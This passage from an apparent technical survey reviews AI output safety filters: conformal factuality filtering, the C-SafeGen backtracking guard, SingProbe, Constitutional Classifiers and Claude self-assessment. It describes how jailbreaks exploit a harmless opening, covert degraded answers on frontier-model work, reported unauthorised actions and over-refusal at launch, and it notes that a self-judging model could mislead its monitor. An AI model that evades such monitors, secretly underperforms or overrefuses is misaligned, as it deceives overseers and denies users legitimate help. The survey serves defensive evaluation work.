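The guarantee can fail if the new questions, the model or the way of splitting answers differs from those used in calibration. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on GPT-4's answers and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With several kinds of score, correctness fell below the target, most clearly on MATH.

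They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free outputs fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought that share back to the target but produced many more empty outputs. This fix also requires a good estimate of how common such errors will be. When the estimate was too low, the share of error-free outputs stayed far below the target.

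A milder form of the problem can be partly corrected. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. They then estimated which kinds of questions were more common in the test set and resampled the calibration set to match. The table shows the results for a 90% target, grouped by the risk of false claims.

| Risk group | Error-free, uncorrected | Error-free, corrected | Claims kept, uncorrected | Claims kept, corrected |
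|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 94% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The share of claims kept fell by half in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe it as comparable. The correction also needs a sample of the new questions, so it cannot protect the first users after a sudden change.

### Claims that depend on one another

Judging each claim separately works better for biographies than for arguments. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give the example of a solution that calculates one slope of a line, then another, and then sets "these" equal. The basic filter deleted the second slope but kept the next step, so the reader can't see where the equation came from.

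One method has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on, and calibration uses this stricter standard. On MATH, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard, while close to 80% of the claims survived. The graphs made no sense for biographies because their facts have no fixed order, and GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions.

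Filtering removed more true claims under stricter targets. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that, at targets above 90%, filtering with the original scores can remove nearly 60% of the true claims. They trained a simple scoring model to learn which scores preserve true claims by simulating the calibration and filtering. In relative terms, it kept up to 141% more claims on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM, a mixed set of reasoning and knowledge questions.

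### Deleting afterwards or correcting during writing

When a mask blocks "1936" during decoding, the model can still write "1937". Deletion happens after the text is written, so the model cannot adapt. Claims the model derived from 1936, such as the bridge's age, stay in the text unless they also score low or a dependency graph links them to the deleted date.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to recover the lost content by giving the filtered solution back to the model and asking it to fill in the gaps. GPT's original error rate was 28%. After filtering at a 95% target, the completed solutions had an error rate of 10% with the dependency graph and 26% without it. So the model can use a filtered text well if the text still makes sense. The guarantee does not extend to the completed solutions, because the calibration covered only the filtered text.

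*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes making doubtful claims vaguer rather than deleting them, which preserves some of their information. For example, the false claim "The bridge opened in 1936" could become the true claim "The bridge opened in the 1930s".

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, use a program that tests each step of a physics solution as the model produces it. When a step breaks a physical law, the program returns to the verified steps and tries another continuation. A conformal guarantee remains possible if the calibration answers go through the same checking and rewriting. Mo and colleagues report 91.7% scientific validity on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, but only 50.1% of the final answers were correct, compared with 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

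## Claim-by-claim safety checks with backtracking

Deleting claims from a finished answer leaves gaps that the model has no chance to fill. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, instead check each claim as soon as the model completes it, and have the model rewrite any claim that fails. They test for safety rather than truth, using a guard, which is a classifier trained to detect categories of harmful text such as violence and hate speech. Their bound on the remaining risk holds in a limited sense, but their proof that this filtering does not distort the model's choice among safe replies is wrong.

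### Writing, checking and rewriting

The method builds a reply as follows:

1. The model writes tokens as usual until it reaches the end of a claim.
2. The guard reads the prompt and the whole reply so far, and gives a probability to "safe" and to each category of harm.
3. If the reply passes, the new claim stays. The software stores the guard's intermediate computation, so the guard never has to process that claim again.
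4. If the reply fails, the software deletes the text back to the end of the previous claim, and the model writes a new one.
5. If repeated deletions stall the reply for too long, the software disturbs the model's own stored computation, for example with random noise, to get more varied text.

The software treats a claim as finished when the model gives a full stop or a line break a high enough probability of coming next, provided the claim has reached a minimum length. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but it finds the ends of sentences rather than claims. "The bridge opened in 1937 and carries two lanes of traffic" makes two claims but might get only one check. A check can also come too early, since a full stop may be probable after "1937" even if the model then continues the sentence.

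The guard's margin for a claim is the probability it assigns to "safe" minus the probability it assigns to the most likely category of harm. The software deletes the claim if the margin is at or below a threshold. For example, if the guard assigns 0.7 to "safe" and 0.2 to "violence", the margin is 0.5, so the software keeps the claim at a threshold of 0.3 and deletes it at 0.6. Raising the threshold lets fewer unsafe claims through, but the model then has to rewrite more harmless ones.

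Kang and colleagues' formula implies that at a threshold of 0 the software deletes any claim for which some category of harm is at least as probable as "safe", and that at a threshold of 1 it deletes every claim, because the margin can never exceed 1. They instead describe 0 as ordinary decoding and 1 as strict enforcement.

### What the risk bound covers

To bound the remaining risk, Kang and colleagues run the whole system on a set of calibration prompts. They define the risk of a reply as one minus the probability the guard gives to "safe". With $N$ prompts and an average risk of $\hat R$, the upper bound $r$ is the solution above $\hat R$ of

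$$\hat R \ln\frac{\hat R}{r} + (1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-r} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. They also compute a bound from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower. If 100 calibration prompts have an average risk of 0.05 and $\delta$ is 5%, the bound is about 0.12. With 1,000 prompts it is about 0.07.

The theorem's proof bounds only the average risk over prompts, although its wording suggests a bound on the risk of a single reply. An average risk of 0.05 could mean that one reply in twenty is completely unsafe.

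A second theorem lets a developer choose the threshold and other settings by testing each candidate against a target risk. The more candidates there are, the stricter each test must be. With ten candidates and a 5% overall chance of error, each test is allowed only a 0.5% chance. In the experiments, every setting kept the risk below the target of 0.10. Higher thresholds gave lower and steadier risk.

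Like the conformal guarantee for facts, the bound assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. This is a weakness in a safety filter because attackers look for prompts its developers did not expect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also state in their abstract that the method can bring the risk asymptotically to any desired level. The conference abstract of *C-SafeGen* linked this claim to an extension for prompts that arrive one after another, but the 2026 text contains no theorem for it.

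The guard's mistakes also affect the bound. If the guard misses a certain kind of harm, replies containing it count as almost free of risk. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares guards on eight sets of labelled responses. The two that Kang and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B, had average F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.66. Ant Group's own guard, described later in this section, scored highest at 0.87.

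### Why the filter distorts the model's choices

In their third theorem, Kang and colleagues claim that, without the random disturbance of step 5, the method writes each safe reply as often as the model would if the software discarded every unsafe reply and started over. They assume that a reply with an unsafe beginning is always unsafe as a whole. This is not always true, because a guard might flag "Some websites recommend mixing bleach with ammonia" even though the next sentence warns the reader never to do it. The theorem is false even when the assumption holds.

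Suppose every reply has two claims. The first is equally likely to be A or B, and both pass the check. The second always passes after A, but only 1% of the time after B. Without a filter, 50% of replies would start with A and be safe, and 0.5% would start with B and be safe. If unsafe replies are discarded and the model starts over, 99% of the final replies therefore start with A. The claim-by-claim method accepts the first claim before checking the second and never reconsiders it, so only 50% of its replies start with A. Masking distorts a model's choices in the same way (see the section on grammar checks).

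The mistake in the proof is in how it adds up the attempts. Let $v$ be the probability that the model writes a particular safe claim at a given step, and $u$ the probability that an attempt fails. The claim can appear at the first attempt, after one failure, after two failures and so on, so its total probability is

$$v + uv + u^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-u}$$

The proof multiplies every term by an extra $1-u$, which reduces the sum to $v$. Suppose only one safe claim is possible after B, with $v = 0.01$ and $u = 0.99$. The correct sum is 1, because the model retries until it writes that claim, but the proof gives 0.01.

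With the correct sum, the method writes a safe reply $y$ with probability

$$\frac{p(y)}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the reply and $a_i$ is the share of attempts that pass at step $i$. Starting over instead divides $p(y)$ by the same number for every reply, namely the share of all replies that pass. The two methods agree only if the product of the acceptance rates is the same for every safe reply.

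### What a bad opening costs

After B, the model needs about 100 attempts to write a second claim that passes. Averaged over both openings, the claim-by-claim method writes 51.5 claims per reply. Starting over after each failure takes about two replies, or four claims, so it is faster and more accurate here. In practice, step 5 would probably interrupt this run of failures, but the theorem does not cover that step.

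When a claim's chance of failing does not depend on the earlier text, rewriting single claims is much better than starting the whole reply over. If each of ten claims passes 80% of the time, rewriting takes 12.5 claims on average and does not distort the model's choices, while starting over takes about nine complete replies.

A bad opening can also make replies less safe. Suppose the guard wrongly passes 1% of unsafe claims. In each attempt after B, the model has a 1% chance of writing a safe claim and a 0.99% chance of writing an unsafe claim that passes. About half of the claims that eventually pass are therefore unsafe, which makes about a quarter of all replies unsafe. If the model started over instead, only about 1% of replies would be unsafe. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, could create a similar situation. The reply might open with a harmless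 "Sure, I can explain that", which passes, and then nearly every continuation would be harmful.

The weights that Lipkin and colleagues use in sequential Monte Carlo would also correct this distortion. Replies that start with A would get a weight of 1 and those that start with B a weight of 0.01, which would restore A's share to 99%. But estimating the lower weight would take about 200 attempts, because the software has to continue until a second claim passes.

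A search can also abandon an opening that has already passed its check. The algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* moves through a tree of partial texts by adding or deleting a step, with probabilities based on how well each partial text is likely to end, so it can go back from B to the start and try A. If it runs long enough, it writes finished texts with the right probabilities even when its estimates for partial texts are imperfect.

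### Results scored by the same guard

Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests. Each request included an added string of text optimised to break the tested model's safety training. They compared C-SafeGen with unfiltered sampling, two kinds of safety prompt, a decoding method that favours safe tokens, and best-of-N with ten drafts. C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk in every comparison, but the paper charts the risks without giving exact figures.

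C-SafeGen was also much faster than best-of-ten, taking about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 when the guard reused stored computation, compared with over 40. If the ten drafts ran one after another, each took about 4 seconds, so C-SafeGen needed less than twice the time of a single draft. Running the drafts in parallel would narrow the gap in time but not in computation. Best-of-ten also had a higher average risk, probably because all ten drafts can be unsafe when an attack works well.

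All of these risks are scores from the guard that decided which claims to keep, so they are open to the same doubt as the FactCC scores for summaries. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. When their guard raised an alarm, the software regenerated that part of the video while pushing the generator's internal state away from the pattern that the guard associates with harm. The guard's average score for the new versions fell from 9.26 to −5.21, far into the safe range. But according to separate detectors, viewers would still have seen an average of 40.7 harmful frames out of 81, compared with 46.3 without any defence and about 6 when the video was stopped at the alarm.

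C-SafeGen only draws new samples, which exploits the guard's weaknesses much less than steering the generator directly. Its results are therefore probably less misleading, but determining how much safer the replies are would require an independent judge. The experiments also did not measure how helpful the replies were or how the filter treats harmless requests, so a method that refused every request would score very well.

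Kang and colleagues report results for "Llama-3.1-8B" and "Llama-3.1-13B", but Meta released Llama 3.1 only with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The older Llama 2 did include a 13-billion-parameter model. It is unclear which model produced the second set of results, so their finding that the larger model was not consistently safer is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### SingProbe: reading risk from hidden states

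A guard that judges only the text so far will accept B, because nothing unsafe has happened yet. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) therefore train a guard to forecast harm from a prefix instead of finding the first prefix that is already unsafe. SingProbe, which Ant Group released in August 2026, may offer such a forecast with very little overhead.

SingProbe is a small network attached to a language model whose weights stay fixed. At every token, it reads hidden states (lists of numbers the model already computes to choose the next token) from three of the model's layers. It turns them into scores for harmful intent in the question, unsafe text in the response, and hallucination. No second model has to process the text, so the probe adds less than 0.5% to the time between tokens on Ling-3.0-flash, Ant Group's own model.

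As with FUDGE, each training label applies to a whole response, so even the harmless beginning of an unsafe response is labeled unsafe. To reduce the effect of these wrong labels, training gives more weight to the tokens in each response that the probe already scores as risky. Early in training, when the scores hardly differ, all tokens count equally. Compared with equal weights on the same data and network, this method raised the average F1 for response safety from 0.854 to 0.873, so most of the probe's accuracy does not come from the weighting.

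The probe wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the responses to mathematics problems, programming tasks and general questions, but these are easier cases than harmless questions about drugs or weapons. Its hallucination score is less reliable than its safety score. On answers that Ling-3.0-flash generated freely, the hallucination score had an average AUC of 0.73, meaning that a random hallucinated answer scored higher than a random correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

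### Forecasting unsafe continuations

To test whether the safety score can predict later harm, Ant Group collected 500 questions, each with the beginning of a response. Every beginning was labeled safe, although 350 came from unsafe examples. The researchers recorded the score at the last token of each beginning, then had the model write eight continuations. A separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, judged the continuations.

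Across all beginnings, 12% of the continuations were unsafe. The share was about 2% in the group with the lowest scores and 43% in the group with the highest. Because the beginnings contained nothing unsafe, the probe's scores could not reflect harmful text already in the response. But the questions may explain part of the relationship, since a harmful question can raise both the score and the chance of an unsafe continuation.

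The forecast is too weak to justify rejecting an opening outright. Even in the highest-risk group, most continuations were safe, so rejecting those openings would discard more safe text than unsafe text. The forecast is more useful as a weight, as in the FUDGE rule. If two equally probable openings came from the lowest-risk and highest-risk groups, the rule would change their shares from 50% each to about 63% and 37%.

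A second experiment tested whether the score can identify which branches to cut. The researchers chose 16 questions with safe beginnings where three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe. For each question, the model wrote 24 different next passages of 64 tokens, giving 384 branches. The researchers recorded the score at the end of each branch and again generated eight continuations from there.

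| Branches removed | Unsafe continuations, removed at random | Unsafe continuations, highest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 76% | 53% |
| 90% | about 76% | about 22% |

With 50% of branches removed, the probe did as well as an ideal rule that removed the branches with the most unsafe continuations. The percentages imply that about 99% of the continuations from the removed half were unsafe. The probe was therefore very good at finding branches almost certain to lead to unsafe text, but it was less good at ranking the rest. With 90% removed, the ideal rule left almost no unsafe continuations, while the probe left more than a fifth.

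These results are stronger evidence than C-SafeGen's because a different model judged the text. But the 16 questions were deliberately chosen as mixed cases, and the judge model is sometimes wrong (its F1 on responses was 0.85). The pruning was also calculated on continuations the model had already written, whereas a working system would need to generate many branches and discard most of them. The experiment did not measure whether the surviving responses were useful.

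### Intervening only when the risk is high

Ant Group also used hidden-state signals to decide when to start a correction that takes more computation. SingProbe-Med monitors AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, for signs of a dangerous error such as a wrong dose. When the risk is high enough, it starts comparing the model's token scores with those of a copy trained to make medical errors. It then favours tokens that the original model scores higher than the copy does, much as context-aware decoding amplifies the source.

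The correction turned 12.6% of the wrong answers into safe ones and another 12.4% into uncertain ones. It also spoiled 1.8% of the answers that were already safe. At these rates, it increases the number of safe answers only if the model originally gives more than about one wrong answer for every seven safe ones.

Applying the correction at every token lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 66.7 to 60.0, whereas SingProbe-Med never activated the correction on that test. Selective use also saves time. Running both models throughout would make an average request take 63% longer, while a single 64-token correction would add an estimated 5%. The shorter correction repaired nearly as many errors (11.7%) but spoiled 2.5% of the safe answers.

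## Safety classifiers in commercial chatbots

The tests of C-SafeGen and SingProbe used prompts that researchers had collected. A commercial chatbot has to filter everything its customers write, and nearly all of that is harmless, so false blocks matter much more than in those tests. A 2022 experiment shows how reliable a filter can be when false blocks do almost no harm.

### A story generator that avoids injuries

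*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a filter on the output of a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction. The model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a threshold, the software rejected the sentence and generated another. After 100 rejections, it produced nothing.

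More than 100 people labelled the examples, so they needed a precise definition of injury. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death counted too. Labellers could answer "unsure", and the researchers trained the classifier to treat those sentences as injurious. In the main test set, two people labelled every example and a third settled disagreements, which arose in 0.4% of cases.

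To set the threshold, the researchers asked people to compare the quality of different continuations of the same story. They then chose the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that people would prefer the filtered continuation at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. At that threshold, the software rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

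The filter rejected about a quarter of all harmless sentences, but quality barely fell. In a direct comparison on 5,000 prompts, the filtered sentences won 49.4% of the time, even though the researchers counted every failure to produce a sentence as a loss. A story can continue in many ways, so another harmless sentence usually works just as well.

Of 100,033 unfiltered examples, 2,447 were injurious, and the final classifier missed two of them. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 2 in 100,000 filtered sentences would still contain an injury, roughly a thousandth of the unfiltered rate. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on two misses. The classifier was much weaker against people trying to fool it. With a special editing tool, they took 26 minutes on average to find an injury it missed. An earlier version passed a scene in which the exclamation "It's your only one!" shows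 that the narrator has lost a hand.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold, and leave open whether other tasks would allow one. A chatbot that rejected a quarter of harmless answers would be of little use. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects needs an answer to that question, and a rejected answer may have no equally good substitute.

### Stopping a reply as it streams

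Anthropic's safety filter for its Claude chatbots is named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In examples from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes training examples for each category, and the researchers use them to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the reply.

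Chatbots usually stream their replies, which means that users see the text as the model writes it. The output classifier therefore estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. As soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply. One way to train the classifier for this is to use the highest estimate so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t}\, \sigma(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the classifier's raw score after token $s$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the probabilities at three successive tokens would be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The reply ends at the second token, so the third never appears. In the earlier example about bleach and ammonia, a stop after the first sentence would cut off the warning that followed it.

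The software around the classifier also has to stop a reply as soon as the classifier flags it. In one trial, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, enough for a substantial paragraph.

According to Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first prototype refused too many harmless requests. The improved version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 queries, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% without them.

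### A cheaper second version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of computation by checking replies in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which, like SingProbe, reuses activations the model has already computed, taking a weighted sum of them at each token. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion.

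If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the reply together. The final score is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's raw score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, for example, the combined score is −0.7, or a 33% probability of harm. The second stage can thus clear a reply that the probe flagged. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

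Cunningham and colleagues want the probe to score a harmless beginning as harmless, rather than predict how the text will end as FUDGE's classifier does, because a single flag blocks everything that follows. Their training therefore gives most weight to tokens that already look risky, as SingProbe's does. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token is less likely to stop a reply.

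The table compares the versions. The first column gives the computing cost of each as a percentage of the older design's cost.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

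Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own copy of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and measured from that rate the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. Developers can change the refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the saving in computation is the clearer achievement.

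The newer design also gave better protection. Testers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per attempt as with the older design, although the figure for the final version is based on a single case. They found no single method that worked on all the test questions.

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. If one query in 200 were about biology and all the refusals fell on those queries, a rate of 0.05% would mean that the chatbot refused one biology query in ten. There is some evidence that refusals are concentrated in this way. At the same refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

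A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its biology classifiers off on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Its staff reviewed some of the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other such gaps were now more likely.

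### Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the software passed certain flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It also passed on requests that looked like distillation, using a model's outputs to train another model. Claude Mythos 5, available only to selected organisations, was the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

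Complaints began almost immediately. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X, "The word 'cancer' is flagged as a biosecurity risk by Claude Fable 5!" The Executive Brief quoted the post under a misleading headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Anthropic's figure covers sessions in which any safeguard was triggered, as maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use* explains. But The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* did report that the model had blocked a greeting. Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker model.

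An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the safeguards had been too strict and that the company was working to reduce false positives in biology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, wrote on X that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

In August, Anthropic explained more fully in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Useful and dangerous research can look alike (making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen), and a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So the blocks that Unutmaz and others reported resulted largely from where Anthropic chose to set the boundary.

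Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. If nearly all biology queries triggered a switch at launch, perhaps one in seven still did after the update, in some cases rightly. The update mainly helped with everyday health questions, coursework and clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic now also offers verified life scientists access to its models with looser biology safeguards.

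Computer security has a similar problem. In *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a security researcher at Cisco argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack, while the attackers can use tools without such limits.

Another safeguard drew sharper criticism because users could not see it. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier language models, it gave worse answers without telling users. AI researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company apologised within days, saying "We made the wrong trade-off" (quoted in WinBuzzer, 2026). From then on, it visibly switched these requests to Opus 4.8 too.

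### What the user sees

When a classifier stops a reply partway, the user is left with a fragment. The software can remove it from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied any harmful text, and removing a harmless reply also takes away the part that was useful. A short delay in displaying the text would help. If the display runs 100 tokens behind the model, the classifier has 100 more tokens to judge before the user sees any text. At 50 tokens a second, the first words would appear two seconds later.

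Switching to a weaker model avoids leaving the user with a partial reply if the classifier flags the request before the reply begins. If it flags the reply midway, the new answer has to replace text that the user has already started to read. The user still gets a complete answer, and for a question about a blood test it may be nearly as good. A false positive therefore does less harm when it leads to a switch than when it leads to a refusal, which may explain why Anthropic was willing to accept so many. But the user has to know about the switch to judge the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

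Regeneration hides failed drafts from the user, so a false block only delays the reply. The system must hold text back until it passes the check, but if it backtracks one claim at a time, as C-SafeGen does, it holds back only the latest claim. Regeneration works well when a draft is harmful by chance, as in Redwood's stories. When the user is asking for something dangerous, stopping or switching is safer, because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful draft to pass by mistake.

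### Checking the conversation afterwards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations after each reply (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The user does not see this exchange, and it does not affect the rest of the conversation.

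The model has just processed the whole conversation and the results are still in memory, so the safety assessment needs only a few extra tokens. It adds less than 2% to the computing cost, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

At a 1% false-positive rate on Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model had judged potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger model, which may itself make mistakes.

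A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking replies, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of the 2026 classifiers. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the method would flag about 8 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones in every 10,000, so 93% of its flags would be wrong. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team. An account with 20 harmless conversations a day would get three or more false flags on only one day in a thousand if such flags were independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a toxicologist will ask about poisons every day.

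If the system blocked requests, attackers could also see which ones it had caught and rephrase them until one passed. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time filter, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case described by 凤凰网, a business customer had sent more than 100,000 requests involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In another, the method led investigators in September to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams in which fraudsters win a victim's trust before taking their money. The system has also flagged cases in which Claude took actions the user had not authorised.

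The method may have made these finds partly because it is less tied to the kinds of harm in its training data. When the researchers removed all fraud examples from that data, the model still caught more than 80% of the fraud cases in the test. Larger models also did much better. At the same false-positive rate, the share of harmful conversations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest.

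O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the same model writes the answer and judges it. A prompt that persuades the model to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but the prompt has not already persuaded it. Similarly, a model that misleads the user in its answer could also mislead Anthropic in its assessment.

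The objection is strongest for conversations in which someone has tricked the model. It matters less for misuse spread across requests that each look harmless, because the model may have helped without being tricked and can recognise the pattern afterwards. The overall figure of 78% combines both kinds of conversation. A better test would take harmful conversations in which a trick had just worked and compare how many the model flags with how many a separate classifier flags.

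## Why a test for truth is hard to write

A safety classifier can work from a written list of forbidden content, but nobody can list every false statement. A factual checker therefore has to compare each claim with evidence, and its result depends on how the claim is worded and what evidence is available to it.

### Claims that lose their context

Many of the checkers described so far judge single claims, so a program first has to split the text into claims, which can remove context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of the claim that John Smith supports government regulations, taken from a sentence about one particular field. A checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence is right. The paper proposes treating missing context as a problem only if restoring it would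 change the verdict.

Giving the checker the whole text can cause a different error, which is to label too many claims as supported. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each model had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. When one small open model, LLM-jp-4, was given only the claim and the deciding passage, it labelled 54% of the claims as supported, close to the true share of 53%. When the researchers added the question and the full answer, the figure rose to 93%, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. The other three open models showed the same bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less.

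Whether a statement is true can also depend on when it is made. "This is the longest bridge in the country" stops being true when someone builds a longer one. The answers to 46% of the questions in this test could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues attached a date to every label.

### Evidence that is missing or in conflict

The annotators could not settle 29% of the claims, even with about nine web pages per claim to choose from. A checker may mistake missing evidence for falsehood, as it may with gaps in a knowledge graph. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that a judge given a simple prompt makes this mistake, which inflates the count of false claims. The paper's own prompt therefore requires an explicit contradiction before the judge may call a claim refuted.

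Sources can also contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. The judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, so that several copies of one page cannot override a single page that disagrees.

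Such verdicts help a human reader, but a filter has to either keep a claim or remove it. A filter that kept only the supported claims in Niwa and colleagues' collection would remove 559 unsettled claims along with the 250 refuted ones, while one that removed only the refuted claims would let all 559 unsettled ones reach the reader.

### True statements that mislead

A text can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a checker can approve a claim after correctly proving that it follows from true premises, but readers will still draw a false conclusion from it.

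Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested one form of this. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split correct summaries of books and television episodes into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a new summary as if they had happened in that order. In one example, Mike had been violent before Amy broke up with him and went out with John. The altered version puts her going out with John first, which suggests that it provoked the violence.

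In one study, GPT-4o-mini scored a correct summary above an altered one 64% of the time when it judged whole summaries, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it used the FActScore method and checked each fact separately. Newer models would probably do better on whole summaries, but checking facts separately would still fail because it loses the order of events. A method that also checked the order did over 8% better than existing methods that split the text.

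Splitting a claim is therefore part of the test and can introduce errors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting preserves a claim's truth.

### How accurate detectors are now

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested current checkers on 9,852 texts with five types of error. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty texts a checker catches and the share of sound texts it passes. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-6 Sol is a general-purpose OpenAI model, and the other two are decision models, which choose among fixed answers.

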